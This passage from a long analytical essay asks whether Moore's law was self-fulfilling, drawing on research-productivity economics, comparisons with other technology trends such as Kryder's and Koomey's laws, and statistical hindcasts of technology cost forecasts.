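Guzey and colleagues also show how four assumptions could reverse the finding. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise in effort to 8-fold, as the economists had already calculated. If half of that research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise falls to 4-fold. If the most gifted engineers also left for software, and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, effort did not rise. And if older, more bureaucratic companies also make it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, doublings have become easier.

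The first two corrections are reasonable. The one for talent relies on a guess that the typical researcher slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%. Wages should already correct for some of this, since less able researchers earn less, although Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows ability so closely. An estimate of what the pace cost should not correct for bureaucracy, because companies have to pay for that too. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it extremely unlikely that the required effort stayed constant. The rise could well be 4-fold or 8-fold instead of 18-fold, but it is hard to argue that there was none.

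### How much harder each doubling became

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the American economy as a whole, which seems strange for such a successful industry. Bloom and colleagues explain it with a simple equation:

growth rate = α × S / A^β

S is research effort, A is the number of transistors on a chip, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. For chips, research productivity fell by 7% a year while A grew by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling therefore makes the next one 2^0.2 times as hard, or 15% harder. Over the roughly 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, this compounds to about the 18-fold rise in research effort that the economists measured.

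The estimated β for the whole economy is 3.4, higher than for chips, so chips were unusually easy to improve. Research productivity in chips fell fast because the industry went through so many doublings, not because each one was much harder than the last.

With β at 0.2, research effort has to double every ten years to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. If effort stopped growing, progress would slow gradually, and the count would rise 14-fold over the next ten years instead of 32-fold.

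### Factories and the companies that can afford them

Factories became more expensive as well. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, so the rule predicts about $94 billion for 2026. Actual costs are well below that. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* reports that a new factory for the most advanced nodes can cost more than $30 billion. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives $20 billion as the usual figure, but $55 billion or more for the Terafab that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas.

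Factories differ in size, so investment per wafer of yearly output is a better measure. The blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* reproduces estimates that rise from $4,649 for the 90 nm node of 2004 to $16,746 for the "5 nm" node of 2020. They double about every eight years, half as fast as Rock's law. Over the same nodes, the estimated price of making a given chip fell from $2,433 to $238, but it had already reached $233 at "7 nm". The "5 nm" factories were new in 2020 and losing value quickly, which raised the price of making chips in them that year.

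Few companies can still afford to keep pace. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names three with "2 nm" processes: TSMC, Intel and Samsung. The Japanese company Rapidus wants to become the fourth, but SemiWiki describes it as years behind TSMC. According to Yole Group, TSMC had about 32% of the world's chip manufacturing in 2025 and 68% of the market for making chips that other companies design. *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026) puts TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 at $60 to 64 billion and Intel's at about $20 billion.

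This concentration makes the future pace less certain. Three companies can easily follow each other's plans without a published roadmap. But if rivalry kept them from slowing down, losing one more company would matter far more than it did when American, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms all competed. A single remaining company could choose its own pace, limited only by what its customers would pay for.

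### A known target or growing demand

Research spending had to rise at roughly the right rate for decades to keep progress steady. Companies may have done this deliberately, since they knew what rate of progress everyone expected and could have hired more engineers whenever the next generation of chips looked harder. Yudkowsky (2013) suggests in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Intel may have adjusted its research spending this way, which would have produced a smooth trend even if the underlying difficulty rose unevenly. He notes that the idea is testable in principle, because someone at Intel would have had to make those decisions, but he did not know of accessible data that would settle it.

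Bloom and colleagues prefer an explanation based on demand. Computers are useful in almost every industry, so chip sales grew quickly enough to make ever more research worthwhile. Under this explanation, nobody had to aim for a doubling every two years.

In the economists' equation, any steady growth in research effort eventually produces steady progress, so demand did not have to grow at one particular rate to offset the growing difficulty. Progress settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β, whatever its initial rate. When chips improve faster than this, the difficulty of improving them grows faster than research effort and progress slows; the reverse happens when they improve more slowly. With effort growing by 7% a year and a β of 0.2, progress tends toward 35% a year, and any deviation halves in about ten years. A steady trend is therefore not evidence that anyone steered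 it. The equation does not prove the demand explanation either, since the economists calculated β by assuming that the equation holds.

The American economy shows a similar pattern. By the same economists' measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth stayed fairly stable or declined. Guzey and colleagues object that this kind of productivity is a poor measure of innovation, but the comparison at least shows that effort can rise while growth stays modest and stable, even when there is no famous target and no company has promised a particular rate.

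The two explanations make different predictions about what companies do when conditions change.

| Event | If companies aimed at the known rate | If demand paid for research |
|---|---|---|
| The next generation proves harder than expected | They raise research budgets and keep the date | Budgets follow sales, and the date slips |
| It proves easier than expected | They spend less and keep the date | The chips arrive early |
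| Chip sales slump | They protect research on the next generation | They cut research, and later generations slip |

To check these predictions, a historian would need each company's research budget for each process node, the node's planned completion date, and what the company's engineers and sales staff expected before work began. Bloom and his co-authors' data are not suited to this because they add up all of a company's research in a year and assume constant growth, which removes the variation in pace that would distinguish the explanations.

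The historical evidence is mixed. The interval between nodes shortened in the 1990s after two years of booming sales, and easier engineering may have helped, so this case fits an explanation based on demand better. But Flamm suggests that memory makers in the 1980s gave up some profit to keep to the expected schedule, which, if true, would be a case of aiming at the known rate.

The AI boom is another test of whether demand sets the pace of progress, though a poor one so far. TechInsights expects chip manufacturing sales to grow by 29% in 2026, to $253 billion. The number of transistors on a single die is nevertheless growing more slowly than before 2020. This may be because much of the new money pays for more factories, which produce more chips of the existing kind, and because research takes years to reach the market.

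### Growth at three levels

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis think self-fulfilment is too weak an explanation. Car makers could also announce that fuel efficiency would double every two years, but no known technology would take them to 1,600 miles per gallon, about six doublings beyond the most efficient cars. In their view, computing can grow exponentially only if three things grow together: the number of components on a chip, the performance of whole computer systems, and the number of people who use them. If one of these lags, the others stop being worth improving.

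Chips have an advantage over cars because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, so an engineer who finds a way to shrink one transistor can shrink all of them. A step of computation also doesn't require a particular amount of material, so smaller parts can do the same work.

Extra transistors help only if software can use them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another and the rest can be divided among n processors, the program runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/n) times as fast as on one processor. Sixteen processors make it 6.4 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. This rule, Amdahl's law, could have made later chips much less useful once clock speeds stopped rising. But many programs can use extra processors to handle more data instead of finishing the same job sooner. If each of the sixteen processors handles its own share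 of a larger data set, the machine does 14.5 times as much work in the same time. Graphics and AI are suited to this, which is why GPUs can use so many transistors.

Finally, chip makers need a growing number of computer buyers, because each generation of factories costs more, and recovering that cost takes a larger market. If each user persuades new people to start using computers at a constant rate, the number of users grows exponentially at first, then levels off as fewer people remain to be persuaded. When nearly everyone in one group of customers has a computer, the industry has to find another product or another group.

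Denning and Lewis show convincingly that belief was not enough, but they do not show that it was unnecessary. Programmers who wrote for the bigger memories they expected were acting on a forecast, and they helped create the demand on which the argument depends. Their argument also does not explain why the doubling took two years instead of three. Growth in each market is exponential only at the beginning, so a smooth trend over fifty years also depends on new markets arriving in time, which their argument does not guarantee.

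### Calendar time or research effort

If the pace depends on research, faster research should change it. Yudkowsky put this point to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had drawn a graph of the computing power that $1,000 would buy. It extended the historical trend past the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should stay the same once minds with a billion times as much computing power were working on it. Kurzweil answered that these minds would keep the trend going. He seemed to think that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the minds' abilities.

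Yudkowsky thought this had the cause backwards. Engineers improve chips, and the time this takes depends on how fast they work rather than on calendar time. In his example, researchers at human speed double computer speed in 18 months. If the researchers themselves run on computers, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so the total approaches a limit of 36 months, by which time speed has become infinite. He meant the example to show that faster researchers would speed up the trend, unless chips happened to become much harder to improve at exactly that moment, and he did not believe the numbers as a forecast.

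Kurzweil gave that reply on the spot. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he considers the view that Moore's law is just "a set of industry expectations and goals", which he attributes to Randy Isaac of IBM. He rejects it in favour of an evolutionary process in which each technology helps to create the next. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over, so his trend is about computing power per dollar, not Moore's law in the strict sense.

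His 2005 appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* is closer to Yudkowsky's position than his spoken answer was. In its equations, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power times the resources that people devote to computing. Progress therefore depends on effort, but the equations also make those resources grow exponentially with time, so effort depends only on the date. The equations have no term for rising difficulty, which Bloom and his co-authors found to be important.

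The economists' equation can show how much the two views differ. The table assumes that research effort has been doubling every ten years and that difficulty continues to rise as the economists estimated.

| Research effort over the next ten years | Growth in transistors if the trend follows the calendar | Growth if it follows research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every ten years | 32-fold | 32-fold |
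| Stops growing | 32-fold | 14-fold |
| Halves at once, then grows as before | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| Doubles at once, then grows as before | 32-fold | 243-fold |

As long as research grows at its usual rate, the views agree, which is why decades of steady progress could not decide between them.

Rising difficulty weakens Yudkowsky's example only modestly. If each doubling makes the next one 15% harder, his series of shrinking intervals adds up to 42 months instead of 36. The intervals would stop shrinking only if each doubling made the next at least twice as hard. The more serious problem is that engineers also have to build machines and factories and process test wafers, and faster minds would still have to wait for these. Yudkowsky accepts that such delays matter, but expects the trend to speed up substantially anyway.

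The pace has changed over time, which counts against a strict calendar view. New nodes arrived faster in the 1990s, and the transistor count of a single die has grown more slowly since 2020. Kurzweil could answer that his trend is in computing power per dollar and can continue through such changes, but a trend defined that way is no longer a forecast about chips.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what forecasters should trust. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a related debate, prefers measured trends to theories about quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as difficulty. Yudkowsky appeals to the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Hanson's caution is justified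 when conditions stay the same, since theories about hidden causes are easy to invent. But the measurements of Moore's law come from a period when research effort was growing by several per cent a year, so a forecaster cannot tell from the curve alone what would happen if that growth stopped or if AI multiplied the effort.

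## Comparisons: trends nobody planned around, and famous trends that slowed

Nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry without Moore's article, so the closest substitute is to compare Moore's law with other trends. Some of these continued for decades before anyone graphed them, and others slowed even though the companies behind them knew exactly what pace people expected.

### Computing before and after 1965

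In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the PCs of 2006. His unit of computing power is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated early machines by how fast they added and later ones by benchmark programs, then joined the ratings into one index. To check that the index had not drifted, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person by a simple formula and 410 billion times as fast by the index, a close enough match for this purpose.

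The cost of a calculation, including the cost of running the machine, fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. The table converts Nordhaus's continuously compounded rates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
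| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

The cost of computing was already halving every year and a half in the late 1940s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes and there was no famous trend to follow. So fast exponential progress in computing did not need Moore's law to get started. Nordhaus estimates that progress slowed slightly in 1965, when Moore published his prediction, but the standard error allows anything from a speedup of about 13 percentage points a year to a slowdown of about 25, so publication could have had a moderate effect.

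The year 1965 may also be the wrong one to look at, since few people noticed the article at first. If the law became influential some time between 1975 and 1985, its effect is hard to see in the series, because progress slowed at the start of that decade and sped up sharply at the end. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

I doubt the speedup of 1985 is evidence that Moore's law was self-fulfilling, because progress in chips did not speed up then. By Flamm's figures, the prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell more slowly from 1985 to 1994 than in the decade before. The speedup probably came from the move to cheap personal computers built around mass-produced microprocessors, which changed the price of computing without changing how fast transistors shrank.

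Kurzweil's chart covers much of the same history, using 49 well-known machines to show how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Kurzweil found that the pace increased, though people often cite the chart as proof of one constant trend. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000.

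The two series differ widely for the early years. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 implies that computing became 10,000 times cheaper, whereas Nordhaus's rates imply a factor of about 12, nearly all of it after 1945. Nordhaus admits that his data from before 1945 may contain large errors, with some estimates of a machine's performance differing threefold, but that can't explain a gap this large. Kurzweil's choice of famous machines may explain part of it, since a machine usually becomes famous by being far ahead of its time.

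They also disagree about the years that matter most here, those just after Moore's article, when any effect of it would begin. Kurzweil's doubling time shortens after 1966, while Nordhaus finds no speedup until the 1980s. Nordhaus has about five times as many machines and tested for breaks, so his series deserves more weight. Kurzweil's accelerating curve has also fit poorly since he drew it. He expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second by about 2023. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best consumer GPU of that time, cost $1,599 and performed about 83 trillion per second with 32-bit numbers, nearly 400 times fewer per dollar than he expected. With 8-bit numbers, it still performed about 50 times fewer.

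Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. CPU speed on a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, but the number of tasks a CPU could complete in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015, because manufacturers added cores. CPU performance has risen roughly 100-fold since 2000, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it more than 2,000-fold. The slowdown happened while Moore's law was as famous as it had ever been.

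Other trends also began before anyone was following them. Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009) describes several. The density of data on hard disks had been growing exponentially since 1956, about half a century before the trend had a name. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves of the falling cost of reading DNA, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall, although laboratories had already been producing one.

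Kelly concluded that exponential progress comes from the technology itself, and that money and competition determine only its speed. If belief drove the progress in chips, he asked, why were the prices of solar panels and batteries not falling exponentially? This argument has not held up, because both became around 90% cheaper over the next decade or so, and they now belong with the dozens of technologies whose costs have fallen exponentially.

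### Rhines's single learning curve

Walden Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks one curve covers the decades before and after Moore. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes Rhines's graph of the inflation-adjusted cost of a switch against the total number of switches ever made. With both axes logarithmic, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips all lie on one straight line, which means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This rule is known as Wright's law, and Rhines considers it "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing.

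On this view, cost depends on cumulative production, and the passage of time has no effect of its own. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of a switch by 30%. If production to date doubles every year, cost falls by 30% a year. If it doubles every two years, cost falls by about 16% a year. Moore's law would then be a side effect of fast-growing sales, and its fame would matter only if it helped to sell chips. It may have helped a little, since Moore wrote the article to win customers.

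But the straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. If cost falls and cumulative production grows by steady percentages each year, plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, whatever made the cost fall. Lower costs may also have increased production, because people buy more switches when switches get cheaper. On axes that cover so many powers of ten, several years of slow progress barely show. Rhines's graph makes it plausible that costs would have fallen without Moore, but it doesn't show whether density would have doubled every two years or every three.

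### Known trends that slowed

Several trends related to Moore's law have slowed. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026), introducing an article on the limits of computing, described the "easy descent" to smaller transistors as stalled. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of that article, reports slowdowns in three less famous trends. Growth in magnetic storage density (Kryder's law) has slowed drastically, growth in computations per unit of energy (Koomey's law) has begun to slow, and growth in optical fibre capacity (Keck's law) is levelling off.

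The figures for fibre in this table are rough. A platter is one of the spinning discs inside a hard disk drive.

| Trend | Earlier pace | Later pace | Main physical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per hard disk platter (Kryder) | Nearly 50% a year, 2007–2011 | About 9% a year, 2011–2024 | Very small magnetic grains lose their data |
| Computations per unit of energy (Koomey) | Doubling every 1.6 years until 2000 | Doubling every 2.6 years after 2000 | End of Dennard scaling |
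| Capacity of a commercial optical fibre system (Keck) | Roughly doubling every year in the 1990s | Around 20% a year since the early 2000s | Stronger light distorts its own signal |

Hard disks are the best comparison, because the companies knew the trend well and some of them set its pace deliberately. According to Kelly, IBM improved disk density by about 25% a year from 1956 until around 1990. IBM owned the patents and could make comfortable profits at this rate. Then smaller rivals began improving faster, and in 1990 IBM ordered its engineers to aim for 60% a year. The rivals responded, IBM spent more on research, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year.

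So for several decades disk makers could evidently have progressed faster than they did, and the pace depended on what the leading company chose and what its rivals forced on it. This supports the idea that a target can matter. It also shows that a company with little competition may choose a slow target, which is relevant now that so few companies make the most advanced chips.

Scientific American made Kryder's law famous in 2005, naming it after Mark Kryder, the chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate. The pace held for a few more years. A single 3.5-inch platter held 200 gigabytes in 2007 and a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) in 2011. By 2024 Seagate had reached 3 terabytes per platter. Growth of 40% a year from 2011, the rate usually quoted for the law, would have brought that to about 79 terabytes.

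Disks store each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip them. Materials that resist this are harder to write on, so Seagate had to develop a laser that heats each spot during writing, which took many years longer than it had hoped. Meanwhile, most laptops switched to flash memory, which left disk makers with fewer customers to pay for the research. Disk makers fell behind even though they had a shared plan, a roadmap that an industry consortium published in 2014. It aimed for 10 terabits per square inch by 2025, but Seagate's 2024 disks stored less than 2.

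Kryder had expected the opposite, telling Kelly that flash would "hit a barrier well before hard drives do". Flash makers got past their barrier by stacking memory cells in layers. Kryder misjudged which of the two technologies would reach its limits first, even though the law is named after him and he had full access to his company's laboratories.

Koomey's law, which describes growth in computing efficiency, is a poorer test of whether fame affects how long a trend lasts, because it slowed before most people had heard of it. Koomey published the trend in 2010, and his blog post *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* quotes the magazine article that presented "Koomey's law" to the public as a finding backed by six decades of data. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, re-examined the data and found that the slowdown had begun around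 2000. Efficiency grows about 14-fold in ten years at the newer pace, compared with about 83-fold at the old one.

The original trend line explained over 98% of the variation in the data. But when efficiency rises by many powers of ten, a straight line on a logarithmic graph can fit almost perfectly and still miss a change in the last decade. A close fit therefore gives forecasters information mostly about the distant past.

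Keck's law is even weaker evidence about the effect of fame, since hardly anyone outside the fibre industry knows it. But fibre does show how much rules and investment can change the pace of a trend. Larry Roberts, who led the design of the early internet, calculated that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until about 1993, then every 12 months after deregulation and the introduction of equipment that sent many colours of light down one fibre. The physical limit came later. Engineers can send more data by using more power, but beyond a certain power the light changes the properties of the glass and garbles the signal.

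If Moore's law lasted because people believed in it, confident predictions of its end should have slowed it somewhat. IBM scientists predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that the law had ten years left. Moore himself once expected it to stop at 250 nm, which the industry passed in 1997. None of these predictions visibly slowed the industry. But perhaps few companies believed them, and Kelly points out that one company that ignored them would have been enough to restart the competition.

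### Armstrong's test

Real comparison cases are scarce, so in 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried imaginary ones. His test is for models that predict an outcome by extending a past trend without explaining its cause. Armstrong asks whether a plausible change to history would alter the outcome but not the trend, or the trend but not the outcome. If either is easy to imagine, the model is probably missing something important.

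He illustrated this with an invented theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. An asteroid could have hit the English Channel in the meantime, which would have changed the outcome but not the theory's input. Or a similar monk could have published similar theses in 1217 and been ignored, and the theory would then have predicted Western dominance by 1617.

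Armstrong then applied the test to three real models. Robin Hanson had predicted another great change in human history about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, probably through machine copies of human brains. He based this on the intervals between earlier changes, such as farming and industry. Armstrong found that this model easily failed the test. With a different climate or fewer animals to domesticate, farming would have begun at another time, which would change Hanson's prediction but not the difficulty of copying a brain. Kurzweil's model failed in a similar way, because it relies on the timing of events throughout evolution.

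Armstrong tested Moore's law by imagining that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that engineers had missed certain transistor designs, or that people had found fewer uses for computers. None of these changes clearly broke the trend. He admitted that this result partly reflected ignorance. Some trivial change might have broken the trend, but nobody could say which, because nobody knew exactly what caused the trend.

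One reader accused Armstrong of going easy on Moore's law, because he had used asteroids and plagues to argue against the other models but not this one. Armstrong answered that Kurzweil's model is supposed to hold across a history full of asteroid impacts, so a few more should not matter to it. Moore's law covers only some decades of industrial history, so the fair equivalent is an economic crisis, and real crises had not noticeably disturbed it. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about asteroids. Another reader suggested that Moore's law seemed robust simply because it was based on about 25 doublings, whereas Hanson's model was based on four cases.

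If Bloom and his co-authors are right that transistor counts would have grown much more slowly with flat research budgets, then the two-year doubling time fails Armstrong's test, because budgets could easily have stayed flat in a world with much weaker demand for computers. The expectation that chips would keep improving still passes.

We can also test the effect of fame by imagining the same history without Moore's article. Other people were close to the same idea. In 1960 the engineer Doug Engelbart gave a talk on the benefits of shrinking circuits, with Moore in the audience. At a conference in 1964, executives from several chip companies made their own ten-year forecasts. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous at the time, but the forecast turned out about right. Without Moore, the industry would probably have had a similar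 forecast under another name, perhaps with a different doubling time. This makes Moore himself less important, but it doesn't tell us what the industry would have done with no such forecast.

### Chips in the Soviet bloc

During the same discussion, Armstrong mentioned some evidence that communist countries had no Moore's law in their own computer industries, so he thought the law might need the qualification "in a market economy". Kelly guessed that a communist world would still have found exponential progress, only more slowly. Bits&Chips draws a similar conclusion from Rhines's learning curve, but neither offers data on Soviet chips.

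The Soviet bloc was behind in chipmaking. Soviet factories began making a copy of Intel's 1974 processor, the 8080, in the late 1970s. East Germany presented samples of a 1-megabit memory chip in 1988, after a very expensive state programme. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years by then, and East Germany never got its version into volume production.

However, a country that always follows five years behind the leader has the same doubling time. The Soviet bloc would have lacked a Moore's law of its own only if the gap kept widening, and a few copied chips are too little evidence to establish that. Because the bloc copied Western chips, its pace depended on the West's, so they aren't evidence of how fast an isolated industry would have moved.

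The case is still evidence that a shared target is not enough. Communist planners had more power to set targets than any trade association, and they could read about Western progress in the same journals as everyone else. But they lacked a mass market and competition between producers, and Western export controls kept the best manufacturing equipment from them. These three differences were present at once, so nobody can say how much of the lag each one caused.

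### How trends get famous

Most of these comparisons are flawed because people rarely name a trend until it has lasted for some time. Suppose that every trend has a 70% chance of keeping its pace through each decade, whether or not anyone knows of it. Of 100 trends, 49 last 20 years and about 17 last 50. If people name a trend once it has lasted 20 years, all 17 of the longest trends are famous, and the 51 that failed early are unknown. Famous trends therefore last longer on average in this example, even though fame has no effect on how long they last.

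Kelly searched for examples of exponential progress and found that performance in each doubled every 8 to 30 months, which he took as a sign of something deep. Kryder offered him a more ordinary explanation, that a company needs a year or two to develop a new product and its engineers can manage about a doubling of performance in that time. Kelly's list is also selective, because he looked only for fast, steady growth, and he notes himself that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady.

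Some trends that once looked as good as Moore's law have stopped. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted aircraft speed records, and the curve implied that a vehicle would reach orbital speed within four years. Hardly anyone believed it, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. By then the speed curve had two successes and more than 60 years of data behind it, while Moore's law had about ten years of data. A sensible forecaster would have trusted the speed curve more, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

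A fairer comparison would take trends that had been equally steady for 20 years, some famous and some obscure, and check which lasted longer afterwards. Even then, the famous trends might last longer simply because well-informed people chose to publicise them. Companies publicise the trends they expect to continue, often with inside knowledge, as Moore did.

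## Forecasting tests: how well past trends predicted later progress

Forecasters who extend a trend seldom know what drives it, so they need another reason to trust the forecast. Hindcasts, which predict past outcomes using only earlier data, can provide one. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made thousands of hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies and found that they could predict roughly how large the errors would be. Researchers in this field call any steady exponential fall in cost "Moore's law", but they are testing extrapolation over time.

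### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond take the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost in year t and call it y_t. Each year it changes by the same amount, plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The drift μ is the average yearly change, so a drift of −0.10 means the cost typically falls by about 10% a year. The shocks n_t average zero and have a standard deviation of K.

An older method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treats any departure from the line as temporary. If solar panels are unusually expensive this year, this method predicts a sudden drop next year. The random walk model starts from this year's price instead, so shocks accumulate. To forecast τ years ahead, it adds τ times the average past yearly change in log cost to the latest log cost. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the history, because the costs in between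 cancel out.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m past changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and because the same mistake repeats every year, it contributes K²τ²/m after τ years. Together:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five past changes (m = 5), the first term is 20 and the second is 80, so most of the error comes from not knowing the drift. With 40 past changes, the second term falls to 10. A short history also gives a poor estimate of K. This doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K² when m is 5, but has little effect when m is large.

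Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allow for it by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ × v_(t−1)

They still forecast in the same simple way but expect larger errors:

expected squared error = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

Setting θ to zero removes the carry-over and gives the earlier formula. With θ at 0.63, the value they chose, squared errors at long horizons are nearly twice as large as with θ at zero.

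### What the hindcasts found

The researchers started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most are industrial chemicals, but the list also includes transistors, DRAM, solar panels, beer and milk. For each technology, they pretended to be in every possible past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent changes, and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Because many of them overlap, the researchers also simulated data sets of the same size to learn how much the errors would vary by chance.

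Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicted. Without autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones, but including autocorrelation with θ = 0.63 gave a good match at nearly every horizon. Farmer and Lafond then divided each error by the size the formula predicted for that technology and horizon. The rescaled errors all lay close to a single bell-shaped curve, Student's t distribution.

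Errors in a ten-year cost forecast for a nylon ingredient and a three-year one for DRAM follow a similar pattern after adjusting for how erratic each cost is and how far ahead each forecast extends. A forecaster with a short record for one technology can therefore use experience with dozens of others to judge how far to trust a forecast. But the technologies' costs fell at different rates, about 39% a year for transistors and about 2% for aluminium.

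The test has some weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the forecast errors, but their direct estimates from the cost series averaged only about 0.25. The higher value may partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes of drift. They also selected the 53 technologies using each complete series, including years after most of the forecasts. A technology that improved for a decade and then got more expensive could drop out of the test, although nobody forecasting during that decade would have known to exclude it. At horizons beyond 11 years, where there were fewer data, real progress was somewhat slower than forecast.

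Forecasts improved with longer histories, at least up to 16 past changes. Too few series were long enough to test beyond that. If drifts had changed often, including older data would have made the forecasts worse.

In a newer test, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million records of individual electronic parts from two distributors' catalogues to track the best available values of properties such as memory clock speed. Progress came in jumps. In 29 properties they studied closely, 78% of the episodes of substantial improvement (gains of more than 26% between observations) lasted a single year. They also report that the first year supplied 79% of the gain over three years. That figure exaggerates how concentrated the gains were, because each three-year window had to begin with a large jump, but the later years did not have to include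 one.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the next advance in 204 properties. One set of models used only the history of the best values, while another also used 20 measures of the products on sale, their makers and the competition between them. The extra data did not improve the forecasts. Costs can thus follow a fairly smooth trend over decades while single properties improve in steps, and obvious extra information about the market does little to help predict those steps.

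### Transistors and solar panels, 5 and 20 years ahead

The formula can turn the published estimates into a forecast. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data, with a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over five years, the logarithm of the cost should change by 5 × −0.50 = −2.5, a 12-fold fall in cost. With m = 37 and θ = 0.63, the standard deviation of the error is 0.75. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations, which means within a factor of 4.5 of the forecast. The table also includes solar panels, which had 34 years of data, a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15.

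| Technology | Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 5 | 12-fold fall in cost | 2.7-fold to 55-fold fall |
| Transistors | 20 | 22,000-fold fall | 590-fold to 820,000-fold fall |
| Solar panels | 5 | 1.6-fold fall | 1.6-fold rise to 4.2-fold fall |
| Solar panels | 20 | 7.4-fold fall | 1.4-fold rise to 75-fold fall |

The 20-year range for transistors is enormous but still useful to a planner, because it implies that the cost would halve every 12 to 26 months on average over the whole period. Solar costs are less erratic from year to year, but their direction is harder to predict because they fall more slowly. By this calculation, panels had a 14% chance of costing more after five years than at the start. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

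### Why Wright's law gives nearly the same forecasts

Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, seems to have a better basis than a trend over time. It comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, and people often interpret it as learning by doing. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested it on 62 technologies against five other formulas. One used only time, and another, Goddard's law, used only annual production, on the theory that progress comes from economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of these variables.

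Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and extrapolation over time was nearly as accurate. Goddard's law did worst at short horizons. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two leading laws are so hard to tell apart. Wright's law says that cost is proportional to Z^(−w), where Z is cumulative production and w measures how strongly costs respond to it. If cumulative production grows exponentially, Z is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this gives

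cost ∝ (e^(gt))^(−w) = e^(−wgt)

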